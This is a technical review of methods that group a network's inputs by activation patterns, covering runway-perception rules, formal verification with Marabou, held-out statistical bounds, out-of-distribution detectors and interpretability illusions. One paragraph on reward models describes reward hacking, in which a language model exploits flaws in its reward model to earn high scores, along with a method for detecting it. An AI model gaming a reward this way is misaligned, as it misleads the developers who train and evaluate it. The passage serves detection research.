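To find out which parts of an image affect a rule, Kadron and colleagues adapted GradCAM++, a method that uses gradients to highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier's output. Instead of using the output, they calculated the gradients for the units in the rule. For an image that satisfied the five-unit rule, the adapted method highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centre line. Boeing's experts expected the network to use this area to estimate the distance. When the team applied GradCAM++ directly to the distance output, it highlighted most of the image.

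This is useful evidence that a rule can make a regression network easier to inspect, although the comparison shows only one image. For ReLU networks, an analyst would also have to change the method to use the sum inside each unit instead of its output, because all five units in the rule are off and an off ReLU unit has a gradient of zero.

A map of one image may show details that don't matter in others, so the team averaged the maps over several images. The average over 236 images highlighted only a very small area, probably because the centre line moves across the picture as the aircraft taxis. Averages over shorter runs of consecutive images were clearer. The maps for two scenes that satisfied the five-unit rule highlighted different pixels, but both marked the distance between the aircraft's nose and the centre line.

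The maps for the seven-unit rule were harder to interpret. In one scene, they highlighted a blue line on the ground, which Kadron and colleagues think probably confused the network. In another, they highlighted nothing, and the team thinks this is because the network had no clear feature to use. The same rule therefore seems to cover two different causes of error, and removing blue lines from the training images might fix only the first.

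### Proofs on a smaller network

A rule that holds for 1,792 images could still fail on another image. Kadron and colleagues wanted to rule this out with Marabou, a solver that searches for an input violating a stated condition. Marabou can find such an input, prove that none exists or run out of time.

The researchers couldn't prove anything about Boeing's network, because Marabou couldn't handle its combination of convolutions and ELUs. They also tried to train a simpler ReLU network on Boeing's data, but it wasn't accurate enough. They therefore used TinyNet, an existing network for the same task. It reduces each image to a grid of 16 × 8 brightness values and has three hidden layers of 16, 8 and 8 ReLU units.

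Correctness was also impossible to prove, because the solver would need the true position for every possible image. The team instead checked limits on the estimated distance, which they call safety properties. They took a run of consecutive images that satisfied the same rule and recorded the lowest and highest brightness of each of the 128 grid cells. These ranges define a box that contains all the images in the run and many others. Marabou then had to check this condition:

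for every x in the box that satisfies the rule, |estimated distance| ≤ 10 metres

The team found rules in 51,462 labelled images. For the 10-metre limit, Marabou proved the condition for 33 of the 111 runs with at least five images. The longest run with a proof had 17 images for that limit and nine for the limits of 8 and 5 metres.

#### How much the rules contributed

Some of the proofs also worked without the rule, because every input in the box met the limit. In those cases, the rule only helped Kadron and colleagues choose the images. For comparison, they built boxes from random sequences of images that met the limit but didn't necessarily share a rule. They obtained no proofs for these boxes, and concluded that rules help find inputs that the network processes similarly.

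The size of the boxes could also explain this result. Suppose a cell's brightness varies over 10% of its range in five consecutive images. In five images drawn at random from an even spread, it would vary over about 67% on average. The random box would be almost seven times as wide in each of 128 dimensions, so it would be much more likely to contain an exception. A fairer comparison would use boxes of equal size, some built from images that share a rule and some from images that don't.

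The term "safety" also overstates the proved property, which limits the network's estimate of the aircraft's position but not the position itself. A network that always outputs zero would meet all three limits even if the aircraft had left the runway.

#### Counterexamples

In a separate set of 7,385 labelled images, the team tested 58 runs of at least two images, and Marabou found counterexamples in 19. Each counterexample lay inside the box and satisfied the rule but gave an estimate of more than 10 metres. To see what such an input might look like to the camera, the team took the most similar image in the run and adjusted its brightness. In 17 of the 19 cases, the adjusted image still satisfied the rule.

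Kadron and colleagues argue that these inputs are more realistic than arbitrary ones because they resemble real images and satisfy the same rule. This is plausible, but a box also contains mixtures that no camera would record, such as the left half of one image joined to the right half of another. Running the adjusted images in a simulator with the controller would show whether they could occur and whether the aircraft would leave the runway.

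#### Proofs in the current tool

Prophecy now runs Marabou automatically, in up to three steps that Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman set out for classifiers. It first tries to prove the rule for a box around all the inputs that support it. If this fails, it fixes the layer's activations to those of one input. If that also fails, it fixes the input too. The last step always succeeds because it covers only one known case. A proof is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst reports which step produced it.

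For the airfoil network, the tool checks whether all predictions in the group lie in this range:

lowest output − 0.192 < prediction < highest output + 0.192

The lowest and highest outputs come from the training inputs that satisfy the rule. If these were 1 and 4, a proof would still allow the network to predict 4 when the true value is 1. Such a proof is more useful when the group's range of outputs is narrower. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman use the example to demonstrate the commands and don't report the rules' precision or whether the proof succeeded.

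### Rules for features that people can name

A developer can act more easily on "the network fails in shadow" than on a list of seven units. Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues therefore replaced the correctness property with features of the scene, such as shadows, skid marks and a visible centre line. They labelled 450 of the runway images by hand, used half to find rules in the dense layers and tested them on the other half. Labelling alone showed that every image came from a cloudy day with good visibility.

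The table gives results on the test half for some of the features. For each feature, it shows the rule that had the highest recall on the first half.

| Feature | Precision | Recall | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line visible | 93% | 100% | 4 |
| Centre line not visible | 100% | 12% | 2 |
| Shadow | 100% | 69% | 3 |
| Dark skid marks | 94% | 44% | 2 |
| No skid marks | 0% | 0% | 2 |
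| Aircraft left of the line | 100% | 75% | 3 |
| Aircraft right of the line | 92% | 95% | 3 |
| Aircraft on the line | 14% | 46% | 6 |

The rule for "no skid marks" failed completely, but it was based on only five images. The rules for left and right are less surprising than they look, because the network's distance output contains this information. Detecting a shadow is more informative, since the network has no shadow output. The activations preserve information about shadows, but the network may not use it.

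The features helped locate errors. Estimates were poor, and often outside Boeing's limits, in images with shadows or dark skid marks, so developers could add more of these images to the training data. The network also performed poorly when the centre line wasn't visible. Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues suggest using the centre-line rules during operation to accept only images with a visible line.

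Judging by the published figures, this check would probably miss many bad images. The rule for a visible line accepted 1,822 of 2,000 images. If its precision and recall were the same as in the table, about 1,694 of these had a line and 128 didn't. The whole set would then include about 306 images without a line, and the check would accept about two in five of them.

#### Replications on classifiers

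In a replication also titled *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) couldn't repeat the runway experiment because Boeing's data is proprietary. They rewrote the software and tested it on classifiers for handwritten digits and lymphoma images. Precision was above 98% for every feature, but average recall was 60% for the digits and 46% for lymphoma. With other network designs, recall rose to about 80%. Retraining a lymphoma network on different parts of the data changed average recall by up to 23 percentage points.

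One way to raise recall is to combine several rules so that an image needs to satisfy only one of them. Each image follows a single path through a decision tree, so it can't satisfy two rules from the same tree, and the rules' recalls add up. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) combined the ten rules with the highest recall for each feature. Recall on the test images rose by 26 points for digits and 31 for lymphoma, while precision fell by less than one point. But the explanation becomes much longer, since the individual rules for digits in the replication had 23 conditions on average, and ten rules of that length would have 230.

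### Using the rules while the aircraft is moving

Păsăreanu and colleagues used rules for incorrect behaviour to check images during operation. If an image satisfies one of these rules, it fails the check and the system takes another image. After a set number of failures in a row, the system stops and hands over to a fallback, such as the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82%) passed. In a simplified model of the aircraft and its controller, the check reduced the estimated probability of leaving the taxiway.

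The model treats repeated failures as independent, so with a failure rate of 17.9%, the chance of three in a row would be 0.6%. But consecutive images are very similar, and Kadron and colleagues found rules for incorrect behaviour that held for as many as 34 or 65 images in a row, so the system would probably stop more often than the model predicts.

These rules use thresholds, some of which distinguish between negative values of an ELU. One condition, for example, requires a unit's value to be at most −0.998. An ELU's output can't go below −1, so the unit meets this condition only when its input sum is below about −6.2. A rule based on on/off states would not distinguish this case from one where the unit is barely off.

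Other recent studies analyse runway networks without grouping images by activations. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the images by lighting, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches a small runway network for the components responsible for its behaviour.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a piece of text, and developers use it to train language models to write responses that people prefer. It usually learns from pairs of responses rather than true scores, but its output is a number on a continuous scale. The score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, as in the bike network.

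In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) grouped responses by these activations. For each of six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity, they used labelled responses and k-means to find group centres. They then measured the distance from a new response's activation vector to each centre. They interpret a short distance to the harmlessness centres as a sign that the score depends more on whether the response is harmful.

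That interpretation goes beyond the evidence. Activation vectors that are far apart can still have the same score, so distance from a centre doesn't measure how much a quality contributes to the score. A more direct test would be to change the activations along the direction between the harmful and harmless centres and record how the score changes.

The distances were still useful for deciding which scores to trust. While training a language model, Huo and colleagues discarded responses that were too far from every centre. The resulting model beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.3% with standard training. Discarding the same number of responses at random gave 54.3%, so the gain came from which responses they removed. Each win rate comes from a single training run, so the five-point gap could partly be chance.

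In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of writing better responses. They use a single reference group, the language model's responses before it trains on the scores. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the hacked responses lay far outside this group in a compressed layer of the reward model.

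Miao and colleagues measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the group varies in each direction. If one unit has a standard deviation of 10 and another, unrelated unit has a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 10 is ordinary for the first and extreme for the second. Unlike ordinary distances between activation vectors, the Mahalanobis distance doesn't change when a unit is rescaled. The method flags a response if fewer than 1% of responses from a bell-shaped reference group would be as far out. A person still has to check whether a flagged response is bad, since a much better response could be flagged too.

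## How far findings hold beyond the inputs examined

Suppose a linear formula comes within 10 bikes of the network's forecast for every examined hour in a group. To extend this finding to new hours from the same city, an analyst needs to test the formula on a fresh sample of those hours. Extending it to every possible input in a region requires a proof, and extending it to conditions absent from the data requires tests on data from elsewhere.

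### New inputs of the same kind

The usual check is to apply the formula to held-out hours and count the failures, where a failure is a difference of more than 10 bikes. If the true failure rate is p and the hours are independent, the probability of no failures in n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 hours without a failure, the analyst can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure in 300 hours would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

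For a regression network, the analyst doesn't have to choose the 10-bike error limit in advance. With the same 95% confidence, at most 1% of similar hours will have an error larger than the largest of the 300 held-out errors, whatever the distribution of errors.

For a rule, n counts only the held-out inputs that satisfy it. If a rule covers 13% of inputs, the analyst needs about 2,300 held-out inputs to get 300 that satisfy it. Testing many rules also weakens the bounds. For 95% confidence that the bounds for 100 rules all hold, the 3 in the formula becomes about 7.6, so 300 cases without a failure give an upper bound of about 2.5% on each rule's failure rate, instead of 1%.

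Consecutive video frames aren't independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent images. Ten passes along a runway, with 30 frames per pass, produce 300 images. If the frames within a pass are nearly identical, they amount to about ten independent cases, and ten cases without a failure only limit the failure rate to 26%. The runway network's test images probably had this weakness. The bike data has a milder form of it because neighbouring hours have similar weather, so holding out whole weeks is safer than holding out random hours.

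#### Why support gives no such bound

A rule's support in the data that produced it can't be used as n. Prophecy, the tool that found the runway rules, keeps only rules with no exceptions in those data. A rule with a high true failure rate can pass this filter by luck, so its lack of exceptions there is no evidence that its true failure rate is low.

The more units there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one matches the correct outputs by chance. Suppose each unit is on or off with equal probability for each image, regardless of whether the network's output is correct. For 18 images, the probability that a given unit is on for exactly the correct ones is 1 in 2¹⁸, or about 1 in 262,000. A layer with 263,168 units would contain about one such unit by chance. A decision tree can combine several units, so it can fit many more than 18 images by chance.

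Gopinath and colleagues searched a layer of exactly this size when they applied Prophecy to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP correctly labelled 98% of 5,173 photographs as cars or trucks. The team took 400 of the correctly labelled photographs and 97 of the mislabelled ones, and looked for rules that predict whether CLIP is right. They used 348 of these photographs to find the rules and 149 to test them.

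| | Rule for correct labels | Rule for incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the rule | 6 | 3 |
| Training images that satisfy it | 277 | 21 |
| Precision on training images | 100% | 100% |
| Test images that satisfy it | 103 | 11 |
| Precision on test images | 67% | 36% |
| Precision from giving every test image this verdict | 67% | 33% |

The first rule's failure rate on the test images was 33%, far above the upper bound of 1.1% that the rule of three gives for its support of 277. The rule accepted 69% of the correctly labelled test images and 69% of the incorrectly labelled ones, so it gave no information about whether CLIP was right. On the full set of photographs, its precision would still be about 98%, because CLIP labels about 98% of them correctly. The rule for incorrect labels was right for 4 of 11 images, a sample too small to distinguish it from guessing.

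These results don't support Gopinath and colleagues' view that the rules show potential. In a second attempt, the team looked for separate rules for cars and trucks. The rules for correctly labelled cars and trucks each had a test precision of 59%, compared with about 34% for guessing. Some of that gain probably comes from telling cars from trucks, which is easier than predicting CLIP's mistakes. The two rules for mislabelled vehicles were right for only 1 of 5 and 3 of 7 test images.

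Rules from small layers and large datasets generalize better to new inputs. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, a rule that Prophecy found over a 32-unit layer covered 917 training images and had 95% precision on new images.

### Every input in a region

Testing on held-out data can show that failures are unlikely but can't rule them out. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, a test checks one specific input, while formal verification covers every input in a chosen region.

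The analyst first has to choose a region of inputs worth proving something about. Most researchers use a small box around a known input, in which each pixel's brightness may change by at most ε. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) showed that any two images of the same digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, differ by well over 0.05 in at least one pixel. The largest ε in the 2021 competition for verification tools was 0.05, so a box of that size around one MNIST image contains no other MNIST image of the same digit.

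#### Regions defined by activation patterns

Geng and colleagues defined the region by an activation pattern instead. For each digit, a unit must be on if it is on for at least a share δ of the digit's training images, and off if it is off for at least that share. Other units can be on or off. With δ = 0.99 and 1,000 training images, a unit that is on for 995 images must be on, while a unit that is on for 950 can be either. Lowering δ constrains more units, which makes the region smaller. The table shows the effect for the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images.

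| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

The solver Marabou then looks for an input that follows the pattern but gets a higher score for another digit. The pattern makes this search easier because fixed units become linear, so the solver has to consider two cases only for units the pattern leaves free.

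The two-unit regression network shows how such a proof works. The claim is that the output is at least 1 for every input that matches the pattern "second unit off", which leaves the first unit free. With the second unit off, the output is 2h₁ + 1. If the first unit is on, h₁ is its sum, which isn't negative, so the output is at least 1. If the first unit is off, h₁ is 0, so the output is exactly 1. These two cases cover every input with x₁ ≤ x₂, which is half of the plane.

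An upper limit can't be proved for the same region, because the output grows with the inputs, from 39 at (10, 10) to 399 at (100, 100). A property of a classifier compares two scores, so it can hold over an unbounded region even if both scores grow. An analyst who wants to prove an upper limit on a regression network's output usually has to limit the inputs too.

It is also hard to tell which inputs produce a pattern, so an analyst may want to prove a claim in two stages. Gopinath and colleagues describe using Prophecy's rules this way. The solver first proves that every input in a set produces the pattern, then that the pattern guarantees the output. In the two-unit network, if x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least 1, the second unit is off, so the output is at least 1.

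#### How much of the data the proofs cover

For a network with four layers of 256 units, Marabou proved that no input following the δ = 0.99 pattern for the digit 1 can be classified as another digit. That pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1. The figure applies only to that digit, although the paper's abstract gives it as a share of all the MNIST data. The looser pattern, with δ = 1.00, covers 99% of the test images of a 1, but even inside a box with ε = 0.2, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong answers.

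In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) start with a proved pattern and remove one unit's condition at a time, restoring it if the solver can no longer complete the proof. Many of the conditions turned out to be unnecessary. Removing them enlarges the region the pattern describes, so the final pattern covers more test data.

| Task | Conditions, before and after | Test data covered, before and after |
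|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 | 751 → 480 | 72% → 99% |
| Handwritten 1 | 745 → 491 | 70% → 99% |
| Handwritten 4 | 712 → 506 | 75% → 97% |
| Breast cancer, label 0 | 102 → 31 | 81% → 95% |
| Breast cancer, label 1 | 93 → 32 | 80% → 94% |

The starting coverage for the digit 1 is 70% here and 84% in the earlier study, although both used δ = 0.99 and a network of the same design. The method is slow, since each digit took more than 700 calls to the solver. A faster version that removes random sets of conditions needed 25 to 33 calls and covered about 93% to 94%. A network can have several minimal patterns, so two analysts who remove conditions in different orders may get different lists of units. Both lists would have valid proofs, but neither would be the only set of units responsible for the answer.

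The example closest to regression is ACAS Xu, a family of networks that help drones avoid collisions. Each network outputs five scores, one for each steering option. For one kind of encounter, Geng and colleagues examined the area of the input space that belongs to the advice "weak left". Boxes around three reference points covered 4% of this area, and a pattern learned from the whole area covered 26%. Removing unnecessary conditions from the pattern raised its coverage to 32%, which left about two thirds of the area without a guarantee.

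#### What limits the solvers

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verification is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every network, although solvers have improved rapidly. Patterns don't remove this difficulty. In the benchmark results for *Marabou 2.0* (2024), some queries about activation patterns were still unanswered at the one-hour time limit. For others, the solver found a satisfying input, which is normally a counterexample. Geng and colleagues also estimated patterns for VGG-19, an image network with 8,192 units in the layers they studied, but the network was too large for any proof.

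*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how a solver can give an exact answer for a ReLU network but often uses approximate bounds to save time. It may then fail to prove a true claim, though it will never prove a false one. Suppose both inputs of the two-unit network lie between 1 and 2. The first unit's output is then between 1 and 3, and the second's is between 0 and 1. Combining these ranges gives a forecast between 2 and 7, but the true minimum is 3, because the outputs that would give 2 can't occur together. A solver that uses only these ranges can't prove the true claim that the forecast is at least 2.5.

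*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) adds a probabilistic mode to a verification tool for cases where a full proof isn't feasible. The mode uses conformal inference, which turns errors on sample inputs into a range that should contain a new output with a chosen probability. This range is similar to the bound from 300 held-out errors and also depends on new inputs being like the sample.

#### What a proof leaves out

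Even a complete proof covers only the inputs in its region. The network may or may not misread an image of a 1 that doesn't follow the pattern. The share of future images that will follow the pattern is a statistical estimate, so a coverage figure of 84% depends on the test images being typical.

The proof also doesn't establish that the network's output is correct. At δ = 0.99, four test images with other labels follow the pattern for the digit 2. If Marabou proved that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 2, the network would be certain to misclassify those four images, assuming their labels are right. In regression, the true value is unknown for nearly every point in a region, so solvers instead check whether the network's prediction stays within set limits, as they did for the runway and airfoil networks.

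A region can also contain inputs that never occur in practice, such as a sine and cosine pair that matches no hour of the day. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that most attempts to define correctness depend on which inputs the network receives in operation. To avoid irrelevant counterexamples, the analyst has to describe the possible inputs, and the value of the proof depends on how good that description is.

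### Inputs unlike any in the data

An input can be far outside the data and still fall in a known group. In the two-unit network, (2, 1) and (2000, 1000) have the same on/off pattern, and the same formula gives outputs of 4 and 4,999. This happens in every ReLU network because the number of activation regions is finite and each region is convex. A straight line leading away from an input can't return to a region it has left, so beyond some distance it stays in one region and the forecast changes at a constant rate. A faulty sensor that reports a temperature of 500 degrees could therefore produce the same on/off pattern as an ordinary hot afternoon.

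A new activation pattern is not reliable evidence that an input is unfamiliar either. In the spam data that Barua and colleagues studied, nearly half of the regions containing test emails contained no training emails, although all the emails came from the same dataset. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore mostly use the activation values, or combine them with the patterns.

#### The radio receiver

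Tuononen and colleagues tested whether their groups could separate familiar signals from unfamiliar ones. They created signals whose echoes arrived over a longer period than any in the receiver's training data and counted how many of them the clustering placed in a group.

| | Baseline method | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar signals placed in a group | 15.6% | 2 signals |
| Familiar test signals placed in a group | 91.8% | 79.0% |

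The revised method caught almost every unfamiliar signal but left 21% of the familiar ones without a group, compared with about 8% for the baseline. If 100 of 10,000 signals were unfamiliar, the baseline would catch 84 of them and raise about 810 false alarms, while the revised method would catch nearly all 100 and raise about 2,080. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed signal is compared with a false alarm.

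The team sees the result as indirect support for its clustering, but each method was tested at only one setting. A stricter version of the baseline might also have caught more unfamiliar signals while raising more false alarms. Nearly all the training signals were in one large group, so the test mainly shows that the method can recognise the edge of the familiar data, not that the divisions inside the data are real. The team also says the method needs testing in more varied conditions.

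#### Rare paths

Kroeger and Bindschaedler adapted their original method to flag inputs whose path through the clusters is rare. They reduce each layer's activations to six numbers, including the mean, maximum and variance, and fit a Gaussian mixture to them. If a new input fits its most probable cluster worse than nearly all of that cluster's training inputs, the method replaces the cluster's number with −1. It then looks up how often the resulting path occurred in training. For example, the path 2→5→1 might be common, while 2→−1→1 might never have occurred.

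Tests of the method covered three image classifiers, each with seven sets of unfamiliar images. The average AUC was 0.97 for all three. At a setting that accepted 95% of familiar images, the method accepted 6% to 7% of the unfamiliar ones. A common baseline, which uses the classifier's confidence in its answer, accepted 21% to 72%.

These results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose the number of clusters using a collection of random images that was also one of the seven test sets. Many of the other sets were easy to recognise, such as pure noise, or house numbers shown to a face classifier. They tested the method only on classifiers. It doesn't need class labels, so it would work on a regression network without changes, and it might be more useful there because such a network usually gives no confidence score.

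Smaller changes to an input can also move it to a different cluster. When photographs of faces were slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled, the share of layers in which an image kept its cluster fell to 77%, while the classifier's accuracy was still 90%. An explanation based on an image's path through the clusters would therefore have changed for many images that the network still classified correctly.

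#### Boxes around groups

In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) group inputs by on/off patterns and use numerical values to set each group's limits. For a fully connected ReLU network, they cluster the training inputs by how many units differ in state between two inputs. Within each cluster, they record the lowest and highest sum for every hidden unit before ReLU is applied, and these ranges form a box. To score a new input, they count how many of its sums fall outside each box and take the smallest count.

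This solves the problem of unbounded regions. Suppose a cluster in the two-unit network contains the inputs (2, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 2). The first unit's sums are 2, 3 and 4, and the second's are 1, 2 and 1, so the box runs from 2 to 4 for the first unit and from 1 to 2 for the second. The input (20, 10) has the same on/off pattern, but its sums are 29 and 10, both outside the box, so it gets the maximum score of 2. The input (2.5, 1) has sums of 2.5 and 1.5, both inside the box, so it scores 0.

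The score is more useful than a yes or no because ordinary inputs will often violate a few limits. If a cluster has 100 training inputs, a new input of the same kind has about a 2% chance of falling outside the observed range of any one unit. In the bike network, which has 320 hidden units, such an input would violate six limits on average. An earlier version of the method flagged an input after a single violation. With Yahiaoui and colleagues' score, the analyst can set the threshold using held-out familiar inputs.

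The method reportedly separates familiar from unfamiliar images well on several classifier benchmarks. It uses separate boxes for each predicted class. A regression network has no classes, so an analyst would have to compare each input with all the boxes or make separate boxes for different ranges of the forecast.

No detector of this kind can find a change that doesn't affect the inputs. On the first morning of a transit strike, the bike network might receive the same 19 numbers as on an ordinary working day. Its activations would then be identical, so every method described here would place the hour in its usual group, even if the forecast were far too low.

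### Descriptions that fit only one dataset

The analyst's description of the groups may also fail on new data even when the network behaves consistently. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined single units in BERT, a language model, by looking for a pattern in the sentences that activated each unit most strongly. Within one dataset, a unit often seemed to represent a single simple concept, but in another dataset, the sentences that activated the same unit followed a different pattern.

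The same thing could easily happen with groups. In Washington, the hours with the highest forecasts might mostly be warm late afternoons on working days, so an analyst might call the group "the commute home". If the same network were applied to a seaside town, that group might contain sunny weekend afternoons. The original name would depend on both the network and the Washington data. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing such interpretations on several datasets.

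Variety within a dataset reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied units that predict a particular next word, using examples from a large collection of smaller datasets. The examples that activated each unit most came from at least two of these datasets, which makes a pattern they share more meaningful. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a unit's strongest activations came only from a certain kind of text.

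#### Simplified models

A surrogate can match the network closely on familiar data and still fail on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained language models on artificial tasks, such as processing strings of matched brackets, and on code completion. They then simplified the models' internal representations, in some cases by clustering them, and compared the simplified versions with the originals.

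The simplified versions matched the original models better on data like the training data than on several kinds of systematically different data. In some cases, the original was correct on the new data and the simplified version failed. In others, the simplified version did better than the original. Both are failures of explanation, because a simplified version should reproduce the original's mistakes as well as its correct outputs.

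The same kind of gap can arise in regression when a surrogate merges two activation regions. Suppose a network with one input has a slope of 1.7 in one region and 1.9 in the next, which extends to infinity. A surrogate that uses a slope of 1.8 for both can be nearly exact within the range of the data. Beyond that range, its difference from the network grows without limit, by 0.1 for every unit increase in the input, and tests within the range would not reveal this.

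*Position* (2026) also argues that explanations create an illusion of understanding if researchers validate them only on the data distribution that produced them. It cites evidence that common measures of an explanation's faithfulness can mislead on data from another domain, so an analyst may not be able to tell from the fidelity score that an explanation no longer holds. It recommends treating an explanation as a hypothesis that should predict when the network will fail and which changes would alter its behaviour. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports that two ways of explaining language models looked convincing under standard tests but failed once the researchers added controls. Properties of the datasets and methods, including geometric clustering, had produced much of the apparent structure.

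#### The lack of tests on regression networks

Nearly all this evidence comes from classifiers and language models. The receiver study is the closest to regression, but it tested only one kind of unfamiliar signal.

If the REALM study did hold out the latest months, MLM's very large bike error may be an accidental example of formulas failing on unfamiliar inputs. An analyst could test for such failures deliberately, with little effort, by forming the groups from the hours of 2011 and applying the same groups and formulas to 2012, or to another city's bike-sharing system that records the same inputs. For each group, the analyst would compare the formula's output with the network's forecast, and the forecast with the actual number of rentals. If the formula still matched the network but both missed the actual number, the explanation would have held and the network would have failed. If the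 network's forecasts stayed accurate but the formula no longer matched them, only the explanation would need replacing.
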